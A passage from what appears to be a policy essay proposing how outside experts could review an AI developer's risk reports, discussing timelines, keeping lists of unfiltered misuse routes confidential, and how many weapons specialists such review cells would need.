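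A longer second list doesn't prove that access helped, because the outsiders have also had more time to think. A developer could check by asking another group to spend the same extra weeks with only the public documents. If that group's list grew almost as much, the internal files added little. The check needs a second set of experts, so it would be worth doing once or twice, but not for every report.

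The process would take at least eight weeks: two for the first list, four for the second and two for the answers. That is a third to almost two-thirds of the time between Anthropic's risk reports. The second stage barely fits within the 30 days that Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers. Outsiders could write the first list from the previous public report, since most premises carry over from one report to the next.

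Secrecy is a harder problem in the second stage because a list of unfiltered routes is what an attacker wants. The outsiders could read the list in a supervised room, leave their notes there, and publish their findings with the official's answers but without the tools' names. Even the first list, though drawn from public facts, collects a threat model's weak points in one place. The Trust could hold it until the company has answered, but set a fixed release date so that the company can't delay it indefinitely.

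Experts may be the scarcest resource, because outsiders who have read the files and heard the company's explanations can't be newcomers again. Replacing all six members of a cell for each of two reports a year would use up 12 people a year at one developer and 60 at five. Possibly fewer than ten experts informed Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, so nobody could staff that many cells with weapons specialists. Replacing only two members each time would cut the number of new people needed by two-thirds, but the other four would already know the company's answers. A developer could instead run the full design once a year on the threat model itself, and have a smaller group check what has changed before each release.
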